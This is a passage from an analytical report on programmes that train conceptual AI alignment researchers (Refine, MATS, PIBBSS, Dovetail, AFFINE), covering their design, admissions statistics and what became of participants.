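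Before the programme began, participants read posts by Critch, Wentworth, Hubinger, Christiano and Soares, who see the alignment problem quite differently. They were to spend the first two weeks studying the history and philosophy of science and then asking how anyone can come to know things about alignment. For the next ten weeks, each participant would repeatedly propose an idea and discuss its assumptions, interesting parts and failings with Shimi. If the two saw a clear way to improve or extend the idea, the participant would continue with it. Otherwise the participant would write it up and start on something else.

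At Refine, Bricman wrote a linked series of alignment proposals, including one on making rule-based ethics work with systems that learn everything by training. In his acknowledgements, he thanked Shimi and all four other participants for discussions or advice. So at least one newcomer got the feedback that Shimi had found missing elsewhere, and much of it came from fellow participants.

Byrnes, Kosoy, Hubinger, Wentworth and another researcher, Ramana Kumar, agreed to look at the work of at least a few participants afterwards and judge whether it excited them. This was a sensible check on Shimi's own opinion, but he had named four of the five as models, and researchers with successful agendas may not be the best judges of ideas that depart from those agendas.

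### A score of zero

Shimi published his retrospective, Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*, in November 2022, a few weeks after the programme ended. He wrote that 0 out of 5 participants had met the target. Two were pursuing their own research ideas, but these were not radically different from established approaches. One was still forming an idea. Another had found a neglected opportunity in field-building (recruiting, training and connecting researchers). The last felt they needed more study before working on alignment directly.

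The programme's yield may still have been above zero. An independent conceptual researcher can work within a familiar approach, so the two people pursuing their own ideas might count. But some participants were working in alignment before they came, and Shimi did not reveal which participant had which outcome, so those two may have been independent from the start.

Shimi also reported that the participants posted about 25 times on the Alignment Forum, became more productive and met many researchers. In a survey at the end, all five said they would highly recommend Refine and that it had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done. Several alignment researchers told Shimi that the participants had a deep understanding of the problem. Other researchers were critical, but he gave the favourable comments extra weight because he considered the field generally negative.

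Most of this is weak evidence. The 25 posts could include many dead ends, because the plan was for participants to write up the ideas they abandoned. Participants can only guess what they would have achieved elsewhere. Anyone who discounts criticism because the critics are usually harsh will struggle to learn from feedback that a programme has failed. Separate verdicts from the five evaluators would have been more informative about the research itself, but Shimi's retrospective gives none.

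### Shimi's diagnosis

Shimi concluded that he had not pursued his target hard enough at any stage. He had advertised on websites and chat groups used by effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible, and by rationalists, a related community interested in better reasoning. The applicants were therefore alike in many ways, and he had no real chance of finding a linguist or a sociologist. He thought every training programme he knew shared this weakness. Even PIBBSS, which had attracted a more varied group, had trouble reaching social scientists.

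He also thought he should have insisted on four traits when choosing people:

- wanting to work on conceptual alignment as soon as possible;
- being able to tolerate the emotional and material difficulties of independent research;
- being able to generate ideas of one's own;
- being able to make mistakes and learn from them.

Most participants did well on these overall, but each had at least one that needed work. Requiring all four would have made selection much harder. If half of otherwise suitable applicants had each trait, and the traits were unrelated, only one in sixteen would have them all. Selecting that strictly requires a large pool of applicants, so the loose selection was partly a result of the narrow advertising.

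His last criticism was of the teaching, which had mostly consisted of feedback on ideas and discussion of two of his own theoretical frameworks. He now wanted a broad tour of current research, an early effort to find as many holes as possible in existing accounts of alignment, and explicit exercises, such as working out how a piece of research would lead to a solution. He thought the participants did come to understand the problem well, but that if they had done so earlier, he could have spent less time translating their ideas into a form relevant to alignment.

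These changes might well have helped, but they would also have brought back some of the influence that Shimi designed Refine to avoid, because participants who tour current research pick up its assumptions along with its results. The original design hadn't fully avoided this problem either, since a sole mentor who teaches his own frameworks also passes on his assumptions.

### Why there was no second group

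When he planned Refine, Shimi hoped to repeat and expand it if it worked. By November he had begun to doubt that training people to invent new agendas was the right goal. He now thought the difficult questions were what has to happen for anyone to solve alignment and what kind of person could do it, and that this training left those questions to the next generation. He accepted that this could be right if there was plenty of time, or if he had no ideas of his own. But he expected less time than that, and he led a team at Conjecture that was working on these questions. He also judged himself worse at field-building than almost everyone he knew who did it.

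The other reason he gave was that MATS was doing a great job of increasing the number of conceptual researchers. This fits poorly with his argument in July that MATS trained people for existing agendas and so did not address the lack of variety. One reader of the retrospective pointed out that MATS still matched each trainee with a mentor and did not emphasise new agendas. Shimi replied that the MATS organisers were adopting some of his ideas and giving trainees a broader view of the field. He didn't expect MATS to reach people from very different backgrounds, but he thought PIBBSS might. His decision to stop was therefore mainly a judgement about the best use of his own time, and is weak evidence about whether someone else could have made the model work.

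### What five people can show

With no successes among five people, the usual 95% confidence interval for the underlying success rate runs from zero to about 52%. The result rules out little beyond the most optimistic hopes for the programme. Even if one participant in ten founded a radically new agenda, which would be an excellent rate, a group of five would contain no founder 59% of the time.

At that rate, a programme would need 29 participants to have a 95% chance of producing at least one founder. Because Shimi was the only mentor, his time would have been a tighter limit than money. The stipends would have come to about $260,000, which is modest for a new line of alignment research, but mentoring six groups of five would have taken him a year and a half without a break.

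The small number of participants makes the diagnosis less reliable, as well as the score. Because nobody met the target, Shimi had no successful participant to compare with the others, and he could not tell whether the missing traits, the teaching or bad luck was responsible. Another reader asked whether MATS or similar programmes had statistics on how many conceptual researchers they produced. Shimi didn't know of any, so he also couldn't say whether Refine had done worse than the alternatives.

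He also judged the results early. Most of MIRI's recruits took years to go from a first workshop to a job there, even with MIRI's list of problems to work on, so developing a new agenda from nothing in three months would have been remarkable.

### The participants after Refine

All five went on to other work related to AI safety. Tamsin Leake came closest to the original target. By early May 2023, about six months after Refine ended, Leake had founded Orthogonal, a European nonprofit for agent foundations. *Orthogonal's Formal-Goal Alignment theory of change* (carado, 2023), which Leake wrote under a pen name, describes its approach. The plan is to write down, in mathematics, a goal that would lead to a good world if an AI pursued it, and to design an AI that takes such a goal as input and chooses actions that achieve it. Leake and a colleague, Julia Persson, later published a mathematical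 version of their leading candidate for the goal, known as QACI.

Whether this raises the score to 1 out of 5 depends on what "radically different" means. Leake had a distinct agenda and an organisation to pursue it. But the work belongs to an established branch of conceptual research, and Leake wrote in *Orthogonal* that the new organisation largely shared MIRI's view of the risk from AI, so Shimi could reasonably have kept the score at zero. Leake was a success by the looser standard of yield, although an undated profile listing Leake as head of research at Orthogonal doesn't show how long the work lasted.

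Paul Bricman continued with philosophy for a while. He used a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund for a project on how to define truth and truth-seeking in terms suited to modern AI, and he credited Conjecture with giving him space to explore related ideas. By December 2023 he was at the company Straumli AI, working on how to test models for dangerous knowledge. Publishing a test about bioterrorism normally means publishing the correct answers. *Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposed publishing only a scrambled code for each answer. Anyone with the answer can compute the code, but the code is hard to reverse. A tester scrambles the model's answer in the same way and checks whether the codes match.

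Chin Ze Shen moved into AI governance after more than a decade as an engineer in the oil and gas industry. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's page *Chin Ze Shen*, he used his time at Refine to explore what AI safety could learn from engineering safety, and he now helps turn research into text for technical standards. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) traces step by step how six kinds of risk could lead to disaster. He also contributed to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, a survey by Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026). This work relies on argument and classification, so it could generously be called conceptual, but its main purpose is to help companies and regulators manage risk.

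Linda Linsefors now works mainly on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. In one project, Linsefors and colleagues set the internal values of a small network by hand to test a mathematical account of how many separate computations can share the same network. Much of this work is mathematical, but it is closer to empirical than to conceptual research because the researchers can run the network and check whether it behaves as predicted.

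Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel has probably had the largest effect on how newcomers enter the field. He may be the participant with the field-building opportunity, but it could also be Linsefors, who has helped run the training programme AI Safety Camp. Since 2024, he and others have announced a series of conferences on alignment theory, meetings on agent foundations and a new alignment journal. Gietelink Oldenziel is now executive director of Iliad, an organisation for theoretical alignment research that started in May 2025 and had about 15 to 20 full-time staff by August 2026.

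Iliad (2026) reports that about 68 people joined the first three rounds of its four-week introductory course, between April and August 2026. About 15 specialists wrote the material, which covers several branches of theory. Iliad also runs research fellowships, and those it announced in August last 11 or 14 weeks and come with mentors. Newcomers can therefore get the broad teaching that Shimi wished he had provided, followed by the kind of mentoring he had tried to do without. Iliad also supports new "research bets", Shimi's term for the ideas he had hoped to see at Refine.

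It is unclear how much of this is due to Refine. Iliad's director of education credits the breadth of the course to a network that Gietelink Oldenziel built over the years, and Refine was at most three months of that. The course first ran in April 2026, too recently to know how many participants will become independent researchers.

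## MATS: theory places in a large training programme

MATS, whose growth was one of Shimi's reasons for not repeating Refine, began as a programme for theorists. In late 2021 the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), a university group concerned with threats to human survival, piloted the ML (machine learning) Alignment Theory Scholars programme. SERI wanted more people to work on alignment theory, by which it meant reasoning about alignment from first principles instead of running experiments. Hubinger, then at MIRI, was the only mentor.

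In January 2022 a forum post, *Challenges with Breaking into MIRI-Style Research*, complained that newcomers had almost no way into agent foundations. MIRI no longer seemed to run internships or workshops, and people who tried the work and failed would have learned little that other employers wanted. One commenter, almost certainly Hubinger, hoped that MATS could provide "a good pipeline for people interested in doing theoretical AI safety research". The comment lists "me-style" research among the kinds the programme might support, and Hubinger was its only mentor at the time. He also hoped to run many such programmes every year and open them to public applications.

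The pilot selected its trainees through a work trial. SERI asked the discussion leaders of an introductory AI safety course for promising participants, interviewed them, and paid those it liked to work ten hours a week for six weeks. They read Hubinger's reading list, then each rewrote and extended an existing piece of alignment research. Hubinger judged the results, and those who passed spent two months researching problems from his list. A mentor learns far more from sixty hours of someone's work than from an application form. Ryan Kidd, who was one of the trainees and now co-directs MATS, recalled on the podcast Into AI Safety that the pilot ended up with five people.

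### Theory's shrinking share

MATS soon reached the size its first mentor had hoped for. It had 58 trainees in winter 2022–23, 98 in summer 2025 and about 120 in summer 2026, when it also had about 100 mentors. The number of conceptual researchers among the mentors did not grow to match.

SERI announced 17 mentors for winter 2022–23. On a strict count, five of them did mainly conceptual work: Wentworth, Soares, Kosoy, Critch and Stuart Armstrong. Of these five, only Wentworth is among the 15 mentors that Rocket, Gil and colleagues list for the following summer, so the share fell from 29% to 7%. The fall would be smaller on a looser count, because Hubinger and others who did some conceptual work stayed on, and Kosoy came back the next winter. MATS didn't necessarily turn the others away. Soares, for example, was losing hope in technical alignment research around this time.

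Shimi had wanted more researchers like Wentworth, who mentored in at least three MATS programmes in a row, starting in summer 2022. Most trainees outside Wentworth's stream did other kinds of work. In summer 2023, a third of final projects were tests or demonstrations of what AI models do, and a fifth were attempts to work out the mechanisms inside them.

The published papers are also mostly experimental. MATS's *Winter 2023* lists eight from the winter 2022–23 group, and seven of them report experiments on AI models. The eighth, by trainees Johannes Treutlein and Rubi Hudson with Caspar Oesterheld and Emery Cooper, is a mathematical paper on scoring rules, which reward forecasters for accuracy. Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters do best by reporting their true beliefs, as long as the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. The paper examines what happens when it does, which matters for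 any AI system built to give people predictions.

Suppose a bank has a 30% chance of collapsing if a trusted forecaster announces 0%, and each percentage point added to the forecast raises the real chance by half a point. Only a forecast of 60% would be accurate once announced. A common scoring rule penalises the forecaster by the squared gap between forecast and outcome, counting a collapse as 1 and survival as 0. Announcing 60% gives an average penalty of 0.24. Announcing 100% gives only 0.20 because it makes the outcome more predictable, even though the real chance would be 80%. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, for yes-or-no questions where the forecast's influence is limited, scoring rules can be designed to make the best-scoring forecast as close to accurate as desired. No rule can guarantee this when there are three or more possible outcomes.

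So at least two trainees helped produce a real theoretical result in the programme's early years. MATS's page lists 11 citations for the paper, and between 22 and 757 for each of the seven experimental papers. Theorists also publish much of their work as forum posts, which a list of papers leaves out. A programme that judged its streams by papers and citations would conclude that theory was the worst use of its resources, whether or not that was true.

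### Funders and the change of name

Funders directly influenced the mix. Trainees who wanted to continue after the summer of 2023 had to apply for an extension, and MATS accepted 25 of the 33 who applied. Rocket and colleagues say that outside funding, typically from the Long-Term Future Fund or Open Philanthropy, was an important consideration. MATS treated this funding as an independent check on quality. But Open Philanthropy had expressed strong reservations about MIRI's research in 2016, so a trainee in that tradition could have failed the check because of a funder's view of the whole field.

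The job market had a less direct effect. MATS interviewed employers in 2024 and found few openings for theorists outside the established research directions. A programme that wants its trainees to find work will adapt to that demand, and so reproduce the field's existing priorities, including any neglect of theory.

Wentworth and Kidd disagree about why money and people go elsewhere. Wentworth thinks people prefer to work on oversight and on testing models because these are easier than foundational theory. He finds theorists noticeably smarter and more experienced, and suggests that MATS ends up with more middling researchers because it offers more of the accessible work. Kidd rejects this explanation in *All of Ryan Kidd's Comments + Replies*. He does not accept that leading empirical work is easier in practice, and thinks the gap comes mainly from differences in worldview and in how clearly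 each kind of work defines its problems.

Wentworth's evidence was how smart people seemed when he talked to them or watched them present. He proposed comparing the standardised test scores of trainees in different areas. MATS didn't collect those scores, and Kidd said that many applicants got full marks on the two tests it did use, so those tests could not have separated the best applicants from the good ones. Whether Wentworth is right remains open, but if he is, adding theory places would not help much unless MATS also attracted stronger applicants.

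Kidd has also said that about half of the technical research MATS supports is basic research. But his example was interpretability, which researchers can usually test on real networks, so the figure does not mean that half of the research is conceptual. He would like to give some trainees one or two years to explore, so they don't have to compete for six-month grants so early in their careers. That would especially help theorists, whose results take longer.

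The name has changed along with the programme. By 2023 "Alignment Theory" had become "Alignment & Theory", which made theory one subject among others. *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025), a call for applicants of 24 November 2025, still used that version. By May 2026 MATS stood for Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security. The new name describes most of the work more accurately, but it is weak evidence of a further retreat from theory, because the summer 2026 programme had a theory track with hundreds of applicants.

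### Summer 2026 admissions

Applicants for summer 2026 ticked the tracks that interested them. A language model screened out those who clearly fell short, and further automated grading decided who went on to the last stage. In that stage, they applied to particular streams, and each stream reviewed its applicants and ranked those it might take. The highest-ranked received offers and the rest went on a waiting list. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the figures for each track. The last row of the table is the total minus the theory applicants.

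| Applicants | Applied | Reached last stage | Ranked by a stream | Received offers | Offers per ranked applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticked Theory | 687 | 229 | 75 | 36 | 48% |
| Ticked Empirical | 1,683 | 638 | 147 | 107 | 73% |
| All | 2,203 | 804 | 189 | 126 | 67% |
| Did not tick Theory | 1,516 | 575 | 114 | 90 | 79% |

The Theory and Empirical rows overlap because applicants could tick several tracks. The last row avoids this overlap and shows a sharper contrast. Among ranked applicants, 48% of those who ticked Theory got an offer, against 79% of those who did not. A gap that large would almost never occur by chance. Theory applicants were 31% of all applicants but 62% of the waiting list (39 of 63).

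Streams ranked 33% of the theory applicants who reached the last stage and only 20% of the others. Ranked theory applicants were less likely to get an offer, however, so 16% of each group went from the last stage to an offer. Theory mentors may have found more people worth taking than they had room for, or they may just have written longer lists and would have been reluctant to take anyone near the bottom.

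The number of places was certainly a limit of some kind, because every track had a waiting list. The figures can't show how many of the 39 would have become good theorists. The theory mentors could provide much better evidence by saying which of them they would have taken with unlimited room and time. MATS has also had a shortage of suitable candidates. In summer 2023, one mentor took nobody because no applicant met the mentor's standard.

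MATS also may not have had 36 theory places. Only 19 of the 126 offers went to people who had not ticked Empirical, so at least 17 of the 36 theory applicants with offers had also ticked Empirical, and some of them may have joined empirical streams. Even a place in a theory stream need not involve conceptual research, as the autumn programme shows.

The grading before the last stage could also have excluded some theorists. For the empirical track, MATS combined several scores into one, weighting mathematics at 7% and various kinds of engineering at 28%. These weights are reasonable for empirical work, but an able mathematician who applied to both tracks could easily have missed the empirical cutoff and could then have advanced only as a theorist.

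### How well applications predict performance

Even with enough places, MATS would have to recognise the right people. MATS (2026) compared applications from earlier groups with the ratings that mentors later gave the people admitted. According to its summary, applications explain at most about 25% of the variance in ratings between trainees. But the results for three successive groups were 8%, 34% and 26%, so 25% is closer to the average than to the maximum. Mentors had not yet rated the summer 2026 group.

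CodeSignal, an online programming test, was an especially poor predictor of performance in the programme. Its scores predicted who got in, but in three successive groups they had almost no correlation with mentors' later ratings of participants. The test may still have been useful for turning away weak programmers. If nearly everyone admitted had a high score, the remaining differences between scores wouldn't reveal much.

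Part of the problem is the ratings. Mentors scored several qualities separately, but a trainee who did well on one usually did well on all of them, and a single overall impression accounted for 60–70% of the variation. An impression formed over a few weeks measures ability imperfectly, and no application could predict it very closely. It is an even less certain guide to whether someone will choose good problems five years later.

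Poor prediction matters most when the ability in question is rare. Suppose that applications explain 25% of the variance in ability, that application quality and ability both follow a bell curve, and that MATS admits the 126 people out of 2,203 with the best applications. It would then admit only eight or nine of the 22 most able applicants. The true loss is probably smaller, because mentors also use interviews and work tests, and because MATS could compare ratings only among people it had admitted, which makes applications look less informative than they are across the whole pool. But these figures combine all tracks, and nobody has shown that applications predict success in theory research even this well.

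MATS also tried to measure research taste by having applicants to many empirical streams in summer 2026 assess a hypothetical research direction. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that a ranked applicant outscored an unranked one 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The ordinary combined score did about as well, at 62%. The two scores were almost unrelated, so using both should work somewhat better than using either alone. But a stream's decision to rank an applicant is itself only a prediction that the applicant will do good work.

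The 24 applicants MATS flagged for misusing AI tools averaged 64.2, almost the same as the top group of honest applicants, at 64.4. A written exercise of this sort can therefore reward whoever has the best AI assistant. Streams ranked only three of the 24 flagged applicants.

Rocket and colleagues argued that a few exceptional trainees would account for most of the programme's effect, and that MATS should therefore filter hard, preferring to reject a strong applicant rather than admit a weak one. The first claim is plausible, and MIRI's experience with Garrabrant supports it, but the policy does not clearly follow from it. If most of the value comes from a few people who are hard to identify from their applications, rejecting a strong applicant is a large loss, while admitting a weak one takes up a place and some of a mentor's time.

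One answer is to admit more people provisionally. Neel Nanda, who mentors interpretability researchers, planned to put about 32 candidates through five weeks of online work before choosing who would join the full summer 2026 programme. The 2021 pilot worked on the same principle. This is harder for theory research, because no benchmark score can narrow down the candidates' work before a mentor reads it.

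### The autumn 2026 theory track

The autumn 2026 programme ran from 28 September to 4 December, and theory was one of seven tracks. The theory track's eight streams differed a good deal in their requirements for applicants and in how much time mentors gave. MATS lists both the requirements and the mentor's time for five of the streams.

| Stream | What it looks for | Supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Trust between agents (Demski) | Philosophical and mathematical skill | One hour individually and two as a group each week |
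| Explaining neural networks mathematically (the Alignment Research Center, or ARC) | A strong mathematical background | At least an hour a week, often two or three |
| Theories of intelligence involving many agents | Clear and curious thinking, with no set qualifications | Mentor present about two days a week |
| AI welfare and moral status | Ideas of one's own about the subject | One hour a week online, plus messages |
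| How networks represent the world (Paul Riechers and Adam Shai) | Significant experience in research or engineering | Meetings in person at first, then weekly |

Another stream built theories of deep learning from simplified models and looked for applicants who knew statistical physics or dynamical systems. A seventh studied how AI systems could prove that their outputs are correct. The last aimed to make AI models better at questions that have no clear right answer and that people can approach only by argument.

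Only two of the eight streams, Demski's and the one on many agents, are clearly conceptual alignment research. The latter starts from the claim that existing theories poorly describe agents that model, threaten or merge with one another. The welfare stream proceeds by argument, but it studies which AI systems matter morally rather than how to make them safe. The others mostly combine mathematics with experiments on neural networks, or prove results whose value is easier to judge. This range is sensible for a theory track, but it means that a count of theory trainees, if MATS published one, would overstate the number learning to do conceptual research.

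The track asked for fellows who could already do independent research, reason formally with ease, and write clearly about abstract ideas. MATS explained that theory questions are open-ended and need people who can direct themselves. That is true, but fellows who can already do this are close to being independent conceptual researchers, which makes the programme's contribution hard to see. The effect of teaching would be easier to see in the stream with no set qualifications, especially as its mentor offered the most contact.

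How much fellows learn about choosing problems also depends on how much say they have in the choice. In summer 2023 about a quarter of trainees had complete control over their research direction, and another quarter picked a project from a list or were assigned one. Demski planned to discuss his current research with his fellows and agree on a topic by the second week. This keeps beginners from spending most of the programme looking for a question, but it also means they mostly start from his questions.

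A fellow who meets a mentor for an hour a week gets ten hours alone with them over ten weeks, out of roughly 400 hours of work. A good mentor can correct a great deal in that time, but ten weeks is short for finding a definition, discovering what is wrong with it and finding a better one. The funded extension, which lasts six to twelve months, probably matters more to theorists than the main programme. MATS says that about 80% of the fellows who applied for it in recent groups got in. With the extension, some people spend more than a year in the programme, which is much closer to the two or three years that MIRI spent getting to know several of its recruits.

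### What happened to the theorists

MATS has published no separate figures for people who trained in its theory streams. In a call for applicants, it said that across all its streams, 80% of those who finished before 2025 were working on AI safety or security, and 10% had co-founded an organisation in the field. These figures include people who run experiments, write policy or secure computer systems, and MATS doesn't say how many do conceptual research.

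In the best-documented survey, from 2024, MATS received replies from 72 alumni of its first four programmes, or 46% of the total. Of those who replied, 78% were doing alignment research in some form. The share among all alumni of those programmes could be a good deal lower, because people with careers to report are more likely to answer such a survey. It would be 36% if none of the alumni who didn't reply were doing alignment research, and 90% if all of them were. Of the respondents, 29% were "conducting alignment research independently", but this described their employment and may simply mean that they had no employer. Many of those continuing in research were interested in the inner mechanisms of neural networks.

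A second survey, in 2025, is harder to use. MATS analysed 106 replies and warns that they came disproportionately from engaged and successful alumni. Its table implies that about 95% worked at AI safety organisations and 81% at leading AI companies, so either the categories overlap heavily or there is an error. The accompanying text puts the share at safety organisations at 50–80% or more. The replies do indicate what alumni thought they had gained, most often research or technical skill (32 people), then a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from their mentor (21). A CV and a reference are less useful to a theorist who has few potential employers.

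That leaves individual cases such as Thomas Larsen, who trained under Wentworth in summer 2022 and under Soares the following winter. Before MATS he had been teaching himself Kosoy's theory because he liked the mathematics. On MATS's alumni page, a copy of which is preserved in Longterm Wiki's *MATS Alumni*, he said the programme had more than tripled his rate of learning and given him a much deeper view of the alignment problem. He continued his research at MIRI, then left to found an advocacy organisation, the Center for AI Policy, and by March 2026 was a researcher at the AI Futures Project, best known for forecasting. By his account the training worked, but he did not stay in agent foundations. MATS chose him for its alumni page, so his career may not be typical.

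Others joined MIRI too. *How MATS addresses mass movement building concerns* mentions that early alumni had founded a team there. One respondent to the 2024 survey described working on "prosaic agent foundations" with MIRI's agent foundations team, presumably applying the theory to AI systems like today's. The survey ran in the first half of that year, shortly before the team left MIRI. Another respondent had spent years applying for AI safety jobs, found short-term grants too stressful, and had begun to doubt that continuing would do much good.

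## PIBBSS and Dovetail: small fellowships for theorists and scientists from other fields

MATS trains far more experimenters than theorists, but several smaller programmes focus more on theory. PIBBSS brings in trained scientists and philosophers who may know little about alignment. Dovetail began with people already committed to agent foundations and tries to turn them into researchers.

### PIBBSS in 2022

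PIBBSS originally stood for Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems. The organisation is now called Principles of Intelligence, or PrincInt, but its fellowship keeps the old name. It was founded on the idea that people who study brains, evolution or economies may know things about intelligent behaviour that AI researchers don't.

The first fellowship ran for 12 weeks in the summer of 2022, with 20 fellows and 14 alignment researchers as mentors. About five fellows were philosophers, four came from physics or complex systems, four from neuroscience or cognitive science, and three from biology. The rest were economists, a chemist and a computational social scientist. Fellows received $3,000 a month. Before the programme began, they spent six weeks in a reading group on AI risk.

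PIBBSS judged that at least six to ten of the 20 fellows made interesting progress, and believed that the fellowship made a significant difference to 12, some of whom changed their research direction or took new jobs. These are the organisers' own estimates, and someone can make interesting progress in a summer without becoming an independent conceptual researcher. Eight of the ten mentors who answered a survey thought the fellowship was at least as good a use of their time as what they would otherwise have done.

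Nine of the 18 projects dealt with general questions about agents, complex systems or minds, and about half of these gained what PIBBSS called research momentum. Five others tried to apply ideas from another science to the foundations of aligning modern machine learning systems. Their results varied more, and mentors were less excited by them. Most of the ones that went well were by fellows who already knew some machine learning.

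PIBBSS attributed the difference to vocabulary. A decision theorist can discuss agency with an alignment theorist in terms that both already use. But a biologist who wants to explain the training of a neural network by analogy with evolution has to work out what corresponds to an organism, a gene or a generation, and there is no agreed answer. If PIBBSS is right, some outsiders can enter conceptual research more easily than work on current AI systems, even though conceptual research has fewer agreed methods. But it may also just be easier to appear to make progress on a subject where no experiment can show otherwise.

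The main failure was that fellows published little by the end of the summer. PIBBSS suspected this was partly because fellows who needed academic papers for their CVs held back ideas they could have posted on a forum within weeks. Other researchers therefore had less chance to criticise the ideas while the fellows were still working on them. Some promising projects also stayed private because the fellow and mentor decided to continue them.

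Fellows with little research experience struggled and needed more structure, so PIBBSS became less willing to accept people without graduate-level experience. Unlike Refine, which advertised narrowly, PIBBSS tried to reach other disciplines, but it still attracted few legal scholars, political theorists or sociologists. Its report describes the applicants' fields but not how many people applied, so readers can't tell how selective the fellowship was.

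### Later PIBBSS fellowships

In *Retrospective*, Nora and Dusan (2024) describe running the second fellowship in 2023, with 18 fellows and 11 mentors. The typical fellow was now finishing a doctorate or already had one, and fellows averaged about three more years of research experience than in 2022. To get more finished work, the organisers asked for three written reports during the summer and ended with a public symposium. They were considerably happier with the resulting research than with the previous year's.

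Some of it was clearly conceptual. Martín Soto worked on updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that would have looked best before it learned what it now knows. The theory is hard to apply to logical facts, such as the result of a long calculation, because the agent has to reason as if it didn't yet know something that was true all along. Soto found an algorithm that has many of the properties he wanted but lacks some important ones, and he worked out which of the desired properties conflict with each other.

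A mentor also reported learning a theorem, proved by a fellow, that a weak form of reflective stability is equivalent to dynamic consistency. Roughly, an agent is reflectively stable if it has no reason to replace its own way of deciding, and dynamically consistent if it later carries out the plans it made earlier. The theorem bears on when an agent trusts its future self, a question Demski, Hsia and Rapoport later asked. A three-month fellowship can therefore produce real theory, at least when the fellow already has the necessary training.

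A handful of the 2023 fellows had no mentor. The organisers allowed this only when they liked the proposed research and had good evidence that the fellow could work alone. They thought it went well and saw it as a partial solution to the shortage of mentors. But it suits only people who need little training, and although such people add to a programme's output, their success isn't evidence that the programme can teach.

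PIBBSS lists 12 fellows for 2024. They spent three months together in London. Six of the eight mentors who rated their project's outcome gave it at least seven out of ten. Yevgeny Liokumovich, an assistant professor at the University of Toronto, moved into the mathematics of how neural networks learn, and Matthew Clarke came from biomedical research to study the inner workings of language models. The organisers wanted better support for fellows after the programme and more technical help for those running experiments. They also had to skip the usual closing retreat because the budget was tight.

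The organisers noticed fellows doing more work on present-day machine learning than in 2023. Only two of the 12 projects clearly belonged to agent foundations. Magdalena Wache studied how causes work across levels of description, such as a gas's temperature and the motion of its molecules, and Mateusz Bagiński tried to clarify what drives a mind to pursue goals. In 2022, about five of the 20 fellows had worked on agent foundations. The drop could easily be chance, but PrincInt also advertised a research post for 2026 in the mathematics of interpretability. PIBBSS may be shifting towards work on present AI systems, as MATS did, although the more conceptual projects did better in its first year.

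One donor gave PIBBSS $25,000 because it mainly supported "blue sky" research, some of it unlikely to pay off but possibly critical if alignment turns out to be very hard (*Why I funded PIBBSS*). The donor compared this with a more applied mix at MATS.

PIBBSS (2026) says that former fellows have gone on to Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute, Google, Oxford and Harvard, among other places. It gives no numbers, and jobs at most of these places could be in empirical research. The same announcement opened applications for a first winter fellowship, in Cape Town from November 2026 to February 2027.

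### Dovetail

Alex Altair advertised the first Dovetail fellowship in September 2024. He had already led an agent foundations project at AI Safety Camp, where his group spent most of three months catching up on the ideas and had little time left for research. This time he had a $60,000 grant from the Long-Term Future Fund to pay people.

Dovetail received 14 applications. Altair interviewed four people and accepted three, and a member of his AI Safety Camp group joined them without applying. He turned some applicants down because they weren't really interested in agent foundations, because their interests were too far from his own, or because they knew too little mathematics. A few were so advanced, in mathematics or in their careers, that he thought he could not help them.

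The fellows wrote four explanations of existing research, two posts with small original results and two that set out ideas not yet in mathematical form. Altair thought none of their results merited a paper. He pointed out that an experimental project can produce a paper in three months even when the outcome is a surprise, because it has a hypothesis to test and data to report. Useful progress in agent foundations seemed to him to take longer. He also admitted that other theorists had made such progress in three months, and that part of the problem might be his own skill, since he had not produced a result in three years of research.

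The fellows had also worked less than full-time. By mid-February 2025 Altair had paid them about $24,000 at $25 an hour, or roughly 240 hours each, which is six weeks of full-time work. He estimated that a newcomer takes three months to get up to speed. Dovetail's later estimate of six weeks is much shorter, but it may describe the same amount of work at full-time hours. The first fellowship ended about when the research could begin, so Altair extended it by four months.

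He was so impressed by the applicants that he wished he had more money to give out. Money probably limited what he could offer, but the figures suggest that it wasn't the main limit on the number of fellows. He accepted three of the four people he interviewed, and he gave no financial reasons for rejecting the others. More than half of the grant was unspent after the first three months. He also couldn't keep up with the technical details of four separate projects, and he regretted not having steered people towards shared ones. More money would have gone first to longer contracts, which the fellows needed, and only then to more places.

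Alfred Harwood has since joined him as a second leader. Dovetail (2025) advertised for a group of about four to six fellows, funded by a grant from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Fellows would be paid at a rate of £36,000 a year for ten weeks, and some could stay for a full year. Between interviews, applicants would spend six to ten hours writing a research proposal, for which Dovetail would pay them £200. This is a much shorter version of the work trial in the first MATS programme.

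One of the suggested projects started from a theorem by Jonathan Richens and colleagues. They proved that an agent able to achieve every goal in a certain large set must contain enough information to reconstruct its environment. Suppose someone asks an agent to bet on whether pressing a button 100 times will open a door more than 30 times. A competent agent bets on the more likely outcome. An observer can work out the chance that the button opens the door by varying the threshold of 30 and watching where the agent switches sides, so that chance must be implicit in the agent's behaviour. Real agents rarely have goals of this kind, and the project was to prove something similar for more plausible goals.

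This is a good problem for a beginner because it has a known starting point and a proof to imitate. The conceptual part is deciding which goals count as plausible. Another suggestion was to "make progress on formalizing the fragility of value", the idea that a goal slightly different from human values could lead to a terrible future. For that problem, the fellow would have to work out almost everything, including what to prove.

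At least six fellows took part the following winter. They included a theoretical physicist, a physics undergraduate and someone trained in computational neuroscience, and several were fairly new to the field. One worked on extending the theorem about agents' knowledge of their environment. *Research Fellowship (2026)* then advertised another ten-week round for people living in the UK, starting by June.

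Money is now less scarce. In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which advises a few large donors, recommended grants totaling $1,019,000 to Dovetail, 17 times the original grant. Almost all of this is to come from Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Open Philanthropy, which had once doubted MIRI's research. At Dovetail's rates, the money would pay roughly 20 people for a year, before other costs. Dovetail's two leaders want regular individual meetings with every fellow and could not supervise that many, so Dovetail would need to find more people able to lead.

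### AFFINE

The Agent Foundations Field Network, or AFFINE, began as an attempt to find a shared home for theorists who had left MIRI when it closed its theory team. It applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund on behalf of several of them. The fund recommended $244,000 for it in 2025 and $203,000 in 2026. This was too little to employ a whole team for long, and theorists kept applying for money individually.

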